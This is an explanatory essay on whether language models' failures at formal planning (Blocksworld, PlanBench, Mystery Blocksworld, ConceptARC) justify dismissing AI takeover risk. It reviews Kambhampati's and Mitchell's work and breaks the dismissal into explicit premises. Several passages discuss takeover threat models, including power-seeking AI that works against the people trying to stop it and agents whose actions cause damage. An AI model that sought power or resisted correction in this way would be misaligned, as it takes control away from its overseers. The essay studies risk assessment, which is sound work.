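# The argument that language models cannot plan and so pose no takeover risk

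## What planning is and how the argument runs

Large language models are the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. Between 2022 and 2024, several prominent researchers argued that these models do not plan or reason and only reproduce patterns from their training text. Some also concluded that fears of an AI takeover were unfounded. That conclusion conflates whether the models could plan with whether an inability to plan was ever a good reason to dismiss the danger. Someone can consistently believe that the models of 2023 could not plan and still think the dismissal was a mistake.

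### Models, agents and takeover

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program whose behavior comes from very many adjustable values instead of hand-written rules. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, then use it to generate text one piece at a time. They usually also train it by rewarding some kinds of output and penalizing others, which is called reinforcement learning.

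A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate text before it answers. Given a scheduling puzzle, it may write out one arrangement, find a clash and start again before giving its final answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 30 governments and international bodies helped to review, attributes these models' better performance to breaking hard tasks into smaller steps. Each answer takes more computing power as a result.

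An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act, see the result and act again. For example, an agent repairing software reads the files, edits one, runs the tests, and edits again if the tests fail. The early experiments behind the claim that language models cannot plan mostly used language models on their own, with no tools and little room for intermediate text.

Takeover here means an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. *Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the standard definition of an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" what it could become. Takeover is one of several ways this could happen. An engineered plague, for example, could do it without any AI being in control.

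AI takeover gets separate treatment because a capable system seeking power would work against the people trying to stop it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup. Bengio and colleagues use the term "loss of control" for much the same outcome. They distinguish it from a slower process in which people hand so many decisions to AI that they lose control without any system having sought it. The argument about planning concerns takeover that a system actively seeks.

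### Planning in the formal sense

Formal planning means finding a sequence of actions that provably turns a stated starting situation into a stated goal, given exact rules for each action. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests for language models, gives the textbook definition, in which a planning problem consists of a domain, an initial state and a goal. The domain lists the facts that can be true or false and the actions available. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can be taken, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

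The standard practice ground is Blocksworld, where one hand restacks blocks on a table, one block at a time. Course notes from Vanderbilt University (2019) set out its four actions. The hand can pick a block up from the table, put down the block it holds, stack the block it holds on another, or unstack a block from the one beneath. It can lift a block only if the hand is empty and the block is clear, meaning that nothing sits on top. It can stack a block only onto a clear one. Stacking X on Y deletes the facts "the hand holds X" and "Y is clear", and adds "X is on Y", "X is clear" and "the hand is empty". The same arithmetic governs every action:

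new state = old state − deleted facts + added facts

The rule applies only when the old state contains all the action's preconditions. A program can therefore check a plan line by line, and researchers call such a program a verifier.

Three blocks are on a table. C sits on A, and B is beside them. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, which can be built in six actions.

| Step | Action | Why the rules allow it | Arrangement afterwards |
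|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is clear, the hand is empty | C in the hand; A and B on the table |
| 2 | Put down C | The hand holds C | A, B and C all on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is on the table and clear, the hand is empty | B in the hand; A and C on the table |
| 4 | Stack B on C | The hand holds B, C is clear | B on C; A on the table |
| 5 | Pick up A | A is on the table and clear, the hand is empty | A in the hand; B on C |
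| 6 | Stack A on B | The hand holds A, B is clear | A on B on C |

No shorter plan exists. C must come off A before A can move, and A and B must both end up on another block. So all three blocks must move, and each move takes two actions.

The puzzle looks trivial, but splitting the goal into "A on B" and "B on C" and achieving them one after the other fails. A planner that starts with "A on B" unstacks C, puts it on the table, picks up A and stacks it on B. Each action is sensible, but B is now stuck under A and can't go onto C until A comes off again, which undoes the part of the goal already achieved. Starting with "B on C" is worse. The planner puts B straight onto C, which is still sitting on A, so A ends up at the bottom of a three-block pile and can't be freed without taking B off C. A planner that kept going back to redo the parts it had undone would need ten actions if it began with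 "A on B" and fourteen if it began with "B on C".

Planning researchers call this the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman's doctoral thesis, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition*. Sussman's program, HACKER, first looked for a ready-made procedure in an "Answer Library" and wrote a new one only when the library had nothing suitable. The solution to the anomaly, which Dyer explains in *CS 540 Lecture Notes*, is to interleave the work on the two subgoals. In the table above, steps 1, 2, 5 and 6 work toward getting A onto B, while steps 3 and 4 put B on C.

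A planner therefore has to know what each action does and also fit the actions together so that one does not interfere with another. Storing every answer in advance soon becomes impractical, because three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, ignoring where each pile sits on the table, and ten blocks in almost 59 million. A planner can instead solve any Blocksworld problem by putting every block on the table and then building the goal arrangement from the bottom up, though this often wastes moves.

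Satisficing planning allows wasted actions, since any valid plan is acceptable. Optimal planning requires a plan with the lowest possible cost, which in the simplest case means the fewest actions. Valmeekam and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4, a 2023 language model from OpenAI, had to put an orange block on a red one. Its six-action plan was valid but not optimal, because two of the actions moved the red block to the table unnecessarily and four would have been enough.

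A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Classical planners, which are specialist search programs, can guarantee both. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) points out that language models guarantee neither, even though the best of them now solve about as many competition problems as classical planners. A verifier can make up for the lack of soundness by rejecting invalid plans, but not for the lack of completeness, because it can't supply a plan the model failed to find.

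A classical planner doesn't depend on the names used in a problem. If the blocks are called "sorrow" and "Tuesday" and "stack" is renamed "forgive", it returns the same plan with the new words in it. Researchers call such renaming obfuscation, and they have used it to test whether a language model follows the rules of a problem or relies on familiar wording.

### Three senses of planning

The everyday sense of planning is much broader than Blocksworld. People plan a house move without a complete list of preconditions, find out halfway that the van is too small, and change the plan. This is practical planning, which means pursuing a goal over many steps in an open, partly unknown setting and revising the plan as results come in. Carlsmith's "agentic planning" is similar. A system plans in this sense if it makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world.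 Carlsmith's examples are travelling from New York to San Francisco and cutting down a tree safely. A program that writes an excellent business plan at a user's request does not qualify, because the plan does not serve an objective of the program's own.

Internal look-ahead is computation inside a model that represents a later step and shapes earlier output to reach it. A poet does something similar when choosing a rhyme before writing the line. A language model produces text one piece at a time, but we can't tell from that alone how far ahead the computation behind each piece reaches. Carlsmith allowed in 2021 that a text predictor might do something like planning while it generates its output, and that the output might not reveal whether it does.

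Evidence about one of these abilities applies to the others only with an extra argument. Classical planners, for example, are excellent at formal planning. Corrêa and colleagues report that these planners typically solve problems within seconds on a single processor core. But nobody fears a takeover by one, because it has no information beyond the rules in its input file. Formal skill alone is evidently not enough for practical planning.

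It is also shaky to infer that a system that fails at formal planning problems will plan badly in practice. Most people would do badly at a fifty-step Blocksworld problem with nonsense names and no paper, yet people run companies and wars. Practical planners can try things, notice failures and use tools. An agent that cannot solve a formal planning problem in its own text might pass it to a classical planner. But the two kinds of planning are connected, because practical projects also contain subgoals that interfere with one another, and a system that never noticed this interference would make the same mistakes repeatedly. A poor Blocksworld score is therefore some evidence about practical planning, but how much depends on how well the system can recover from its mistakes.

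Internal look-ahead is even harder to infer from results. A model could produce a correct plan without looking ahead if the same problem was in its training text. A reasoning model could reach a correct plan by writing out each intermediate state instead of looking ahead internally. And a model might well represent a coming rhyme internally but lose track of which blocks have nothing on top of them in a twenty-step stacking problem.

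### The dismissal as a chain of premises

The inference from "language models cannot plan" to "takeover risk can be ignored" needs more steps than its short form suggests. Written out, the dismissal runs:

1. A takeover needs an AI that plans.
2. Language models cannot plan.
3. Nothing built from language models, or following them soon, will be able to plan.
4. So people can set the risk of takeover aside.

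Some people who take the risk seriously support premise 1. Bengio and colleagues write that loss of control would probably require a system to operate on its own for long periods and carry out complex plans. Carlsmith makes agentic planning one of three conditions for a dangerous system, along with outperforming the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as research or hacking, and understanding what gaining power over people would bring about. They mean practical planning, but much of the evidence for premise 2 comes from formal planning problems. The argument therefore holds only if failure at formal problems also shows failure at practical planning.

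Authors usually leave premise 3 unstated, but the conclusion depends on it. Premises 1 and 2 together show only that the language models of the day could not take over. They don't cover a model released two years later, or a larger system with a language model as one of its parts. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, described such a system in a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, though he was not addressing takeover. He denied that language models plan, then recommended using them to propose candidate plans for external programs to check and refine. If that arrangement works, the combined system plans even though the language model does not.

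The strength of premise 3 also matters, because when the possible loss is this large, thinking a risk unlikely is not enough reason to set it aside. Carlsmith's estimates give a rough sense of scale. In 2021 Carlsmith judged that current AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic understanding or both, which grants something near premise 2. Carlsmith still put the chance that dangerous planning systems would be feasible by 2070 at about 65 percent, and the overall chance of existential catastrophe from them by that date at about 5 percent, and later raised the second figure to above 10 percent. A skeptic who cut the 65 percent to 10 and kept Carlsmith's other estimates would lower the original 5 percent to roughly 0.8 percent. Many people would not call that negligible for an outcome that includes human extinction. Dismissing the risk therefore requires near-certainty about future systems,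 and tests of existing systems are weak evidence for that.

Few authors assert the whole chain. Kambhampati argues for premise 2 in a column whose one remark about danger, that a simple planning problem would stymie a rogue GPT-4, is one Kambhampati calls tongue-in-cheek. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts expect AI never to develop the abilities a takeover would need. This is a strong form of premise 3, and it does not depend on any particular test. Other experts in the same survey consider catastrophe implausible because monitoring would catch dangerous behavior in time. They reach something like the argument's conclusion without premise 2, so evidence that language models can plan would not refute them.

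## Kambhampati's case that language models retrieve plans and do not make them

Kambhampati's research group produced much of the experimental evidence for premise 2, the claim that language models cannot plan. The group's case has two parts, a theory about how language models produce answers and a series of tests of which problems they can solve, and the tests are the stronger part.

### The theory of approximate retrieval

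A classical planner generally takes longer on harder problems because it has more possibilities to search. A language model spends roughly the same amount of computation on each token, the word or word fragment it adds at each step, however hard the question is. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) concluded that such a system "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". They imagine asking a model to answer yes or no to whether a theorem follows from a set of logical statements. No procedure can settle every question of this kind, yet the model replies as quickly as it would to a question about the capital of France, so its answer can't come from searching for a proof.

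In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) instead explains the models' apparent planning as approximate retrieval. Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, a language model builds a likely continuation word by word, blending patterns from many texts, so it may not repeat even a text it has seen. Kambhampati attributes both the models' creativity and their false statements to this blending.

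Retrieval can produce correct answers, which makes it hard to tell apart from reasoning. Kambhampati's example is the old interview question about why manhole covers are round. Answering it may have taken analytical skill the first time an interviewer asked it, but a correct answer now mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions. A language model's training data includes far more of those lists than any candidate has studied.

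The argument from fixed computation works well for one-word answers and less well for long ones. A six-action plan takes dozens of tokens, and the model can draw on the text it has already written, so a longer answer gets more computation. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipate this objection in a footnote and reply that prompting or training a model to work step by step changes the original prompt or training. That reply limits the argument to models that answer directly, so it leaves open what later reasoning models could do.

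Blocksworld requires search only if the plan has to be short. Otherwise, a model could in principle follow the routine of unstacking everything first, which takes little computation per action. So the theory alone couldn't show that language models would fail at Blocksworld.

### PlanBench

Kambhampati's group began testing GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in the summer of 2022, and later turned these tests into PlanBench. For each problem, a program generates a random starting arrangement and a goal in the formal language that classical planners read, and a template turns them into English. The model receives the rules of the domain, usually one or more solved examples, and the new problem. Another program translates the model's answer back into the formal language, and a verifier named VAL checks the plan action by action. Valmeekam and colleagues wanted automatic checking because earlier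 claims about reasoning had often relied on people's impressions of the output.

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested successive OpenAI models on a main set of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks each. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-3 solved 6 of the 600. InstructGPT-3, a version trained to follow instructions, solved 41, and GPT-4 solved 206, or 34 percent. GPT-4 also solved 28 of 200 problems in a second domain, Logistics, where the model had to move packages by truck within cities and by plane between them.

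For comparison, the researchers gave 50 people recruited online one Blocksworld problem each, with the same rules and a solved example. Thirty-nine of them produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible. The comparison favored the people somewhat, since the instructions recommended pen and paper while GPT-4 had to write its plan straight out. But in another version of GPT-4's test, the solved example listed the full arrangement of blocks before and after every action. GPT-4 copied this format, which gave it something like scratch paper, and its score rose only from 206 to 214.

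GPT-4's results on PlanBench's easier tasks suggest where it went wrong. When the new problem differed from the solved example only in the order in which the prompt listed the goals, GPT-4 could copy the example's plan, and it succeeded 77 percent of the time. When it only had to say where the blocks would be after a given series of legal actions, which requires no search, it succeeded 32 percent of the time. A system that can't follow the consequences of someone else's plan will have trouble writing its own, however well it can search.

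GPT-4 also did not do reliably better on problems with shorter solutions. This fits the theory that it retrieves plans, since a program that searches for them should find short ones more easily. But the problems covered only a narrow range of sizes, so the result is weak evidence.

The improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was a problem for Kambhampati's argument because it might have meant that larger models were learning to plan. In an April Twitter thread, Kambhampati (2023) suggested that GPT-4 might instead have seen the group's test problems in training, since they were on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The group changed the words in the problems to test which explanation was right.

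### Mystery Blocksworld

The planning researcher Drew McDermott had introduced renamed domains into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the planners weren't relying on special knowledge of particular puzzles. Kambhampati's group used the same idea in its Mystery Blocksworld, where a clear block has "province", a block on the table has "planet", and an empty hand is "harmony". A held block has "pain", and a block on top of another "craves" the block beneath it.

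In this vocabulary, the three-block problem with C on A and B beside them starts with these facts: C craves A, planet A, planet B, province B, province C and harmony. The goal is that A craves B and B craves C, and the same six actions still solve the problem.

| Step | Ordinary action | Mystery action | Facts it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A | C craves A, province C, harmony |
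| 2 | Put down C | Succumb C | Pain C |
| 3 | Pick up B | Attack B | Province B, planet B, harmony |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Overcome B from C | Province C, pain B |
| 5 | Pick up A | Attack A | Province A, planet A, harmony |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Overcome A from B | Province B, pain A |

The prompt states every precondition and effect, so it contains all the information needed to find the plan. Without a solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 produced 210 correct plans out of 600 in ordinary Blocksworld and 1 in the Mystery version. With an example, it produced 206 and 26. When the researchers replaced the misleading words with random strings of letters and digits, it solved 12 problems with an example and none without. Classical planners still solved every problem, as Kambhampati noted in the thread.

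Kambhampati and colleagues repeated the test on newer models in 2024. The table shows how many of the 600 problems each model solved when the prompt included one solved example.

| Model | Ordinary Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6 | 0 |
| InstructGPT-3 | 41 | 14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 206 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 138 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 170 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 289 | 8 |
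| Llama 3 70B | 76 | 15 |

Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did best on the ordinary version, solving 356 problems without being given an example, but it solved none of the Mystery problems under the same condition. If its advantage had come from a better general ability to plan from rules, some of that advantage should have carried over to the Mystery version.

The collapse rules out the explanation that GPT-4 succeeded in ordinary Blocksworld just by applying the stated rules, because a system doing that would have performed just as well after the words were changed. GPT-4's successes depended on what words like "block" and "stack" mean.

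It does not follow that GPT-4 was retrieving whole plans. A planner might use the familiar words to keep track of the situation, much as a person pictures the blocks, and changing those words would take that help away. The study tested its human volunteers only on ordinary Blocksworld, but people would very likely do worse on the Mystery version too. In the psychologist Peter Wason's card-selection task, most people fail to test a rule about letters and numbers correctly, but many succeed when a similar rule concerns who may drink alcohol. That difference doesn't show that people can't reason.

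But a patient person with a pencil could list the facts, cross them out as actions delete them, and work toward the goal. Some people would notice that the puzzle is about stacking. GPT-4 had a similar opportunity when the example showed the full state at every step, and it solved 54 of 600 puzzles. In one failed attempt, its first move was to attack an object, which requires the object to have "planet". GPT-4 wrote that the object had it, but it didn't. This is equivalent to picking up a block from the table when the block is actually on top of another block.

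The Mystery results are therefore strong evidence that GPT-4 could not do formal planning from written rules, which was the claim that mattered most to planning researchers. They are weaker evidence that approximate retrieval was the cause, because a model that kept poor track of the situation would fail in many of the same ways.

### Fine-tuning, chain of thought and self-critique

Supporters of language models suggested several ways to improve these scores, including fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems, and it then solved 122 of the 600 test problems. Kambhampati later described the group's fine-tuning experiments as showing no significant improvement. That understates the result, since the same model had solved 6 with a single example, though 20 percent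 is still far below what people managed.

Kambhampati's deeper objection is that fine-tuning would prove little even if it worked. In his view, it turns a planning task into a memory task, much as practice turns a person's deliberate calculation into habit. Taken strictly, this view is hard to refute, because any gain from training would count as better retrieval. It becomes testable if it predicts that the gains will disappear on problems unlike the training examples. Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024) found in *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* that fine-tuning on optimal plans improved performance, and they also ran the right kind of test by examining how well their methods worked on unfamiliar problems.

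Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out intermediate steps, often by showing it a worked example. The state-by-state example that barely helped GPT-4 in Blocksworld was one such prompt. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, concluded that the technique works only when the new problem is close enough to the example for simple pattern matching. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) adds that the technique encourages a single line of steps, whereas planning often requires going back and trying another route. In a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, major language models often imitated the worked examples' style without reaching a correct solution.

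Kambhampati was also suspicious of conversations in which a person keeps prompting a model until it gets the answer right. Someone who asks a chatbot "are you sure?" after each wrong plan, and stops after a right one, is supplying the knowledge of which plan is right. Something similar happened with Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to small, unintended cues from people who knew the answer. Kambhampati's test is how the model does when the person doesn't know the answer and so can't steer it.

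In his column for Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati used "chain of thought" to mean repeated human prompting rather than showing the model one worked example in advance, so the effect does not discredit chain-of-thought prompting in general. In the 2024 version of the essay, he drops the label and describes the human prompting directly.

In self-critique, the model checks its own answer, lists the faults and tries again without a person's help. People hoped this would work because checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a completed sudoku. Kambhampati replies that this difference matters only for a system that is actually solving the problem. He argues that a model that retrieves plausible text will also retrieve plausible criticism, whether or not the plan is wrong.

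The group's most telling experiment on self-critique used graph coloring, which means coloring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a color. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, GPT-4 was no better at checking colorings than at producing them. Its results were worse when it criticized its own answers than when its first attempts were kept, because it sometimes rejected a correct coloring and then gave a wrong one. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) found that in planning, self-critique gave worse results than criticism from a sound external verifier. This result is less surprising, since a sound verifier never approves an invalid plan.

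PlanBench's verification task required GPT-4 to judge a plan and identify a fault if there was one. It was right 59 percent of the time, so its checking had some value but was too unreliable to certify a plan. Kambhampati and colleagues allowed that models might improve, since they were skeptical only of those that had not trained on examples of mistakes being corrected.

### Knowing about plans and assembling one

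Many papers in these years reported that language models could plan. Kambhampati's explanation is that the papers mostly tested models' knowledge of what actions do, not their ability to combine actions into a plan that works. Models are good at describing what actions do because their training data includes a great deal of text about actions. Problems like the Sussman anomaly cause trouble when the actions have to be combined.

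Kambhampati's favorite example is a wedding plan. A chatbot can produce a convincing list that covers the venue, the caterer and the invitations, and a reader who never carries it out won't notice that the caterer's deadline falls before the guests have to reply. He also mentions a 2023 news story about travel guidebooks that sellers had largely generated with language models, which disappointed buyers who expected usable plans. He argues that the tasks in the research papers often had only one subgoal or made mistakes easy to undo, and that in other cases a person fixed the conflicts by prompting the model repeatedly.

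One experiment in the 2023 study supports the distinction. LPG is a planner that repairs a flawed plan until it works. On Blocksworld problems, it needed an average of 15.8 search steps when it started from nothing, 20.1 when it started from a random plan, and only 8.9 when it started from GPT-4's plan, so GPT-4's failed plans contained much useful material. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4's plans no longer helped, and LPG needed 16.1 steps with them and 15.8 without them.

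Another experiment only partly supports Kambhampati's account. The researchers rechecked GPT-4's Blocksworld plans while ignoring the facts' deletion by actions, so that no step could undo an earlier one. More of the plans passed, as his account predicts. But when the researchers also ignored all preconditions, so that any action was possible at any time, about 39 percent of the plans still didn't reach the goal. Those plans lacked at least one action the goal required, which interference between steps can't explain.

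### LLM-Modulo

In LLM-Modulo, Kambhampati and colleagues leave the checking of correctness to external programs. The system works as a loop.

1. A user describes the task, and the language model helps fill in missing details. If the domain has no formal rules yet, an expert drafts them with the model's help.
2. The model proposes a candidate plan.
3. The model, or another program, translates the plan into whatever format each critic needs.
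4. The critics examine it. Hard critics check correctness, for instance whether every precondition holds or a trip stays within budget. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and language models may fill this role.
5. If all the hard critics approve, the system returns the plan. If not, a controller combines their criticisms into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

A critic's feedback can be as brief as "try again", or it can list every fault and suggest a repair. The hard critics guarantee the system's soundness only for the rules they check, and its completeness still depends on the model. The design keeps people out of the repeated prompting in steps 2 to 5, partly to save their time and partly to avoid the Clever Hans effect.

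A Logistics problem from the 2023 study shows how the loop worked. Two packages and a plane were at the same airport, and both packages had to go to another city. The solved example in the prompt began by flying an empty plane to the other city to collect a package, and GPT-4's first plan did the same, leaving both packages behind. VAL reported that the package was not where the plan tried to load it. GPT-4 produced another faulty plan, then repeated its first one exactly. Its sixth plan was the first to load the packages before the plane took off.

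The loop raised the scores considerably. Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 Blocksworld problems that GPT-4 had failed and allowed up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL. GPT-4 solved 41 of them, or 82 percent, in an average of under four rounds. Kambhampati and colleagues later described this as GPT-4's performance improving to 82 percent, but that figure covers only problems it had already failed. If the 50 were typical of its failures, the system would solve about 88 percent of the full set. GPT-4 also solved 35 of 50 failed problems in Logistics, but only 5 of 50 in Mystery Blocksworld. A verifier can identify the errors in a plan, but that helps little if the model can't generate a better one.

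Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that LLM-Modulo is wasteful for a problem like Blocksworld, because a classical planner can solve it with far less computing power. They intend LLM-Modulo for tasks that are hard to state in a planner's formal language. They report that in an early trial on travel planning, it raised the success rate about sixfold over earlier methods, the best of which had reached 0.7 percent with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

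### What Kambhampati said about risk

Kambhampati opened the April 2023 thread with a joke, "Afraid of #GPT4 going rogue and killing y'all? Worry not," and suggested giving the model a simple planning problem. GPT-4 had come out the month before, and researchers at Microsoft had written that it showed "sparks" of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The rest of the thread was about the Blocksworld scores and whether they reflected memory or reasoning.

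The column's "tongue-in-cheek" version came later that year. The next sentence begins "Humor aside" and returns to the narrower finding that nothing in the group's studies showed GPT-4 producing executable plans on its own. In the 2024 version of the essay, the joke is in a footnote.

Before GPT-4 was released, Kambhampati discussed superintelligent machines in ASU News' *ASU professor*, an interview from his time as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Asked about AI's effect on society, he brought up the fears of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking and said, "I don't take such a pessimistic view." He expected AI to do a lot of good but also called for vigilance about its consequences. He did not give planning ability as a reason for his optimism.

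None of these statements amounts to a dismissal of takeover risk. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, nonetheless lists Kambhampati's 2024 essay among works that criticize concern about takeover by language models. The essay's only comment on takeover is the footnoted joke. Baum also cites the essay, accurately, as evidence that the models plan poorly.

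The same finding gave Kambhampati's group a serious worry about language models. They attributed developers' rush to build agents largely to "confusing 'acting' with 'planning'". A model that can call outside programs can act, but nothing ensures that its actions will produce the intended result. They wrote that acting without being able to plan was "surely a recipe for unpleasant consequences". They were worried about plans that fail or cause damage because they ignore a precondition, which can happen without an agent seeking power.

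## Mitchell's case that language models lack abstraction, understanding and agency

Kambhampati tested whether a language model could assemble a working plan. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who also works in cognitive science, wrote little about planning between 2022 and 2024. She mostly studied a more basic ability, abstraction, which means drawing a general rule from a few examples and applying it to a new situation. She also argued in public that AI was not an existential threat, mostly for reasons unrelated to her experiments on abstraction.

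### The debate over understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer's *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (2023) cites a 2022 survey that asked language-processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some nontrivial sense, given enough data and computing power. The 480 respondents were almost evenly divided, with 51 percent saying yes.

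People who believed that language models understand language cited test scores. Google's PaLM, a large model from 2022, often matched or beat people on standard tests of reading and reasoning. Opponents replied that a model trained on text learns the form of language without its meaning. It can use the word "tickle", for example, without ever having felt a tickle. They attributed the impression that models understand to the Eliza effect, the human tendency to see a mind in any machine that talks. It is named after a simple 1960s chatbot that fooled some of its users.

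Mitchell and Krakauer were mainly interested in what the scores prove. In one test, a model reads a short argument and picks which of two statements fits it. For example, if the argument is that felons should be able to vote, so a teenage car thief should keep the right to vote, the model has to choose the statement that car theft is a felony over the statement that it isn't. BERT, an earlier Google model, did nearly as well as people. Then a research group noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer. When the group changed the items so that these words no longer helped, BERT did about as well as random guessing. Researchers call relying on such cues shortcut learning.

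On this account, human understanding rests on concepts, which are mental models of what things are and what causes what. Concepts let people draw analogies, imagine how things might have gone differently and explain themselves. Mitchell and Krakauer judged that the best language models of the time lacked these abilities, though they acknowledged that the largest showed "limited sparks" of them.

They also left open the possibility that a model could learn enough correlations to do whatever understanding lets people do, in which case its abilities might count as a new, nonhuman kind of understanding. One of their comparisons is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess at a superhuman level with what looks like an alien form of intuition. AlphaZero beats people at chess without knowing what a game is. A system could conceivably outdo people at gaining power without humanlike understanding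 too, so the lack of it offers little protection by itself. Poor performance on unfamiliar problems, which Mitchell's experiments tested for, would offer more protection.

### ConceptARC

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of 1,000 puzzles made of colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet designed the puzzles to require only basic notions such as objects, counting and simple geometry, so knowledge from text should be of little use.

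Solving one ARC puzzle about counting doesn't show that the solver understands counting, because some trick might work on that puzzle alone. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, therefore chose 16 concepts and made ten puzzles for each, with three test grids per puzzle, for a total of 480. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects that share a shape. In another, the solver keeps only the lines that run in the same direction. In a third, a line divides the grid in two, and the solver copies both halves if they match but only the left half if they don't. Someone who understands sameness should be able to solve all three. The researchers also kept the puzzles easy, because many of Chollet's original ARC puzzles are hard even for people.

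They tested 415 people recruited online, GPT-4, and the program that had won a 2020 competition on Chollet's puzzles. That program searched through combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations. All of them had three guesses per grid. People saw pictures, while GPT-4 received each grid as rows of numbers. Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) later gave GPT-4 fuller instructions and a solved example in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*. The table shows the percentage of test grids solved for some of the concepts and overall.

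| Concept | People | Competition winner | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, fuller prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 94 | 50 | 33 | 37 |
| Clean up | 97 | 50 | 20 | 43 |
| Count | 88 | 60 | 13 | 27 |
| Extend to boundary | 93 | 77 | 7 | 20 |
| Extract objects | 86 | 43 | 3 | 13 |
| Order | 83 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Top and bottom (2D) | 95 | 60 | 23 | 60 |
| All 16 concepts | 91 | 52 | 19 | 33 |

The human average leaves out 67 volunteers who gave empty or nonsensical explanations or failed the simplest puzzles. Their exclusion can't account for the gap, since the average would still have been around 78 percent if all 67 had scored zero. The prompt mattered more, because better instructions raised GPT-4's score from 19 to 33 percent. The first result had therefore partly measured how well the researchers explained the task. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that other prompts might raise the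 score further.

The researchers had also made three especially easy puzzles for each concept, to check that volunteers were paying attention. GPT-4 solved 69 percent of these but only 33 percent of the regular puzzles, while people solved 95 percent and 91 percent. GPT-4 could often apply a concept in its plainest form but not in a less obvious one. People's scores barely differed between the two sets, which suggests that the regular puzzles are not much harder for someone who has the concept.

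Some critics thought it unfair to compare people looking at pictures with a model reading numbers. Mitchell and colleagues therefore showed the easiest puzzles as images to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures, and it solved about a quarter of them. This is weak evidence about abstraction, because much of the failure may have come from misreading the images. GPT-4V couldn't reliably copy out the grids it was shown, and the researchers marked an answer wrong if the model found the rule but misdescribed the resulting grid.

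The winning program beat GPT-4 comfortably by trying out combinations of ready-made operations, and nobody considered it a general reasoner. So a high score on these puzzles would not have shown that GPT-4 was reasoning abstractly either. In a later study, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), reasoning models scored much higher than ordinary language models.

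### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Mitchell studied analogies between strings of letters long before language models existed. In a typical problem, "a b c" changes to "a b d", and the solver has to say what "i j k" changes to. Most people answer "i j l", replacing the last letter with the one that follows it. Webb, Holyoak and Lu, psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported that language models could solve many such analogies without being shown examples. But the alphabet appears in its usual order throughout internet text, so a model might solve these problems because the sequence is familiar.

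In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) checked this by changing the alphabet. For example, a prompt might give an alphabet in which "k" and "t" have swapped places, so that part of it reads "h i j t l m". If "a b c" changes to "a b d", then "i j t" should change to "i j l", because "l" now follows "t". A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet will answer "i j u". On simple problems of this kind, people still did well, while the scores of OpenAI's GPT models fell sharply. The contrast was smaller on more complicated analogies, where both people and models did poorly even with the ordinary alphabet.

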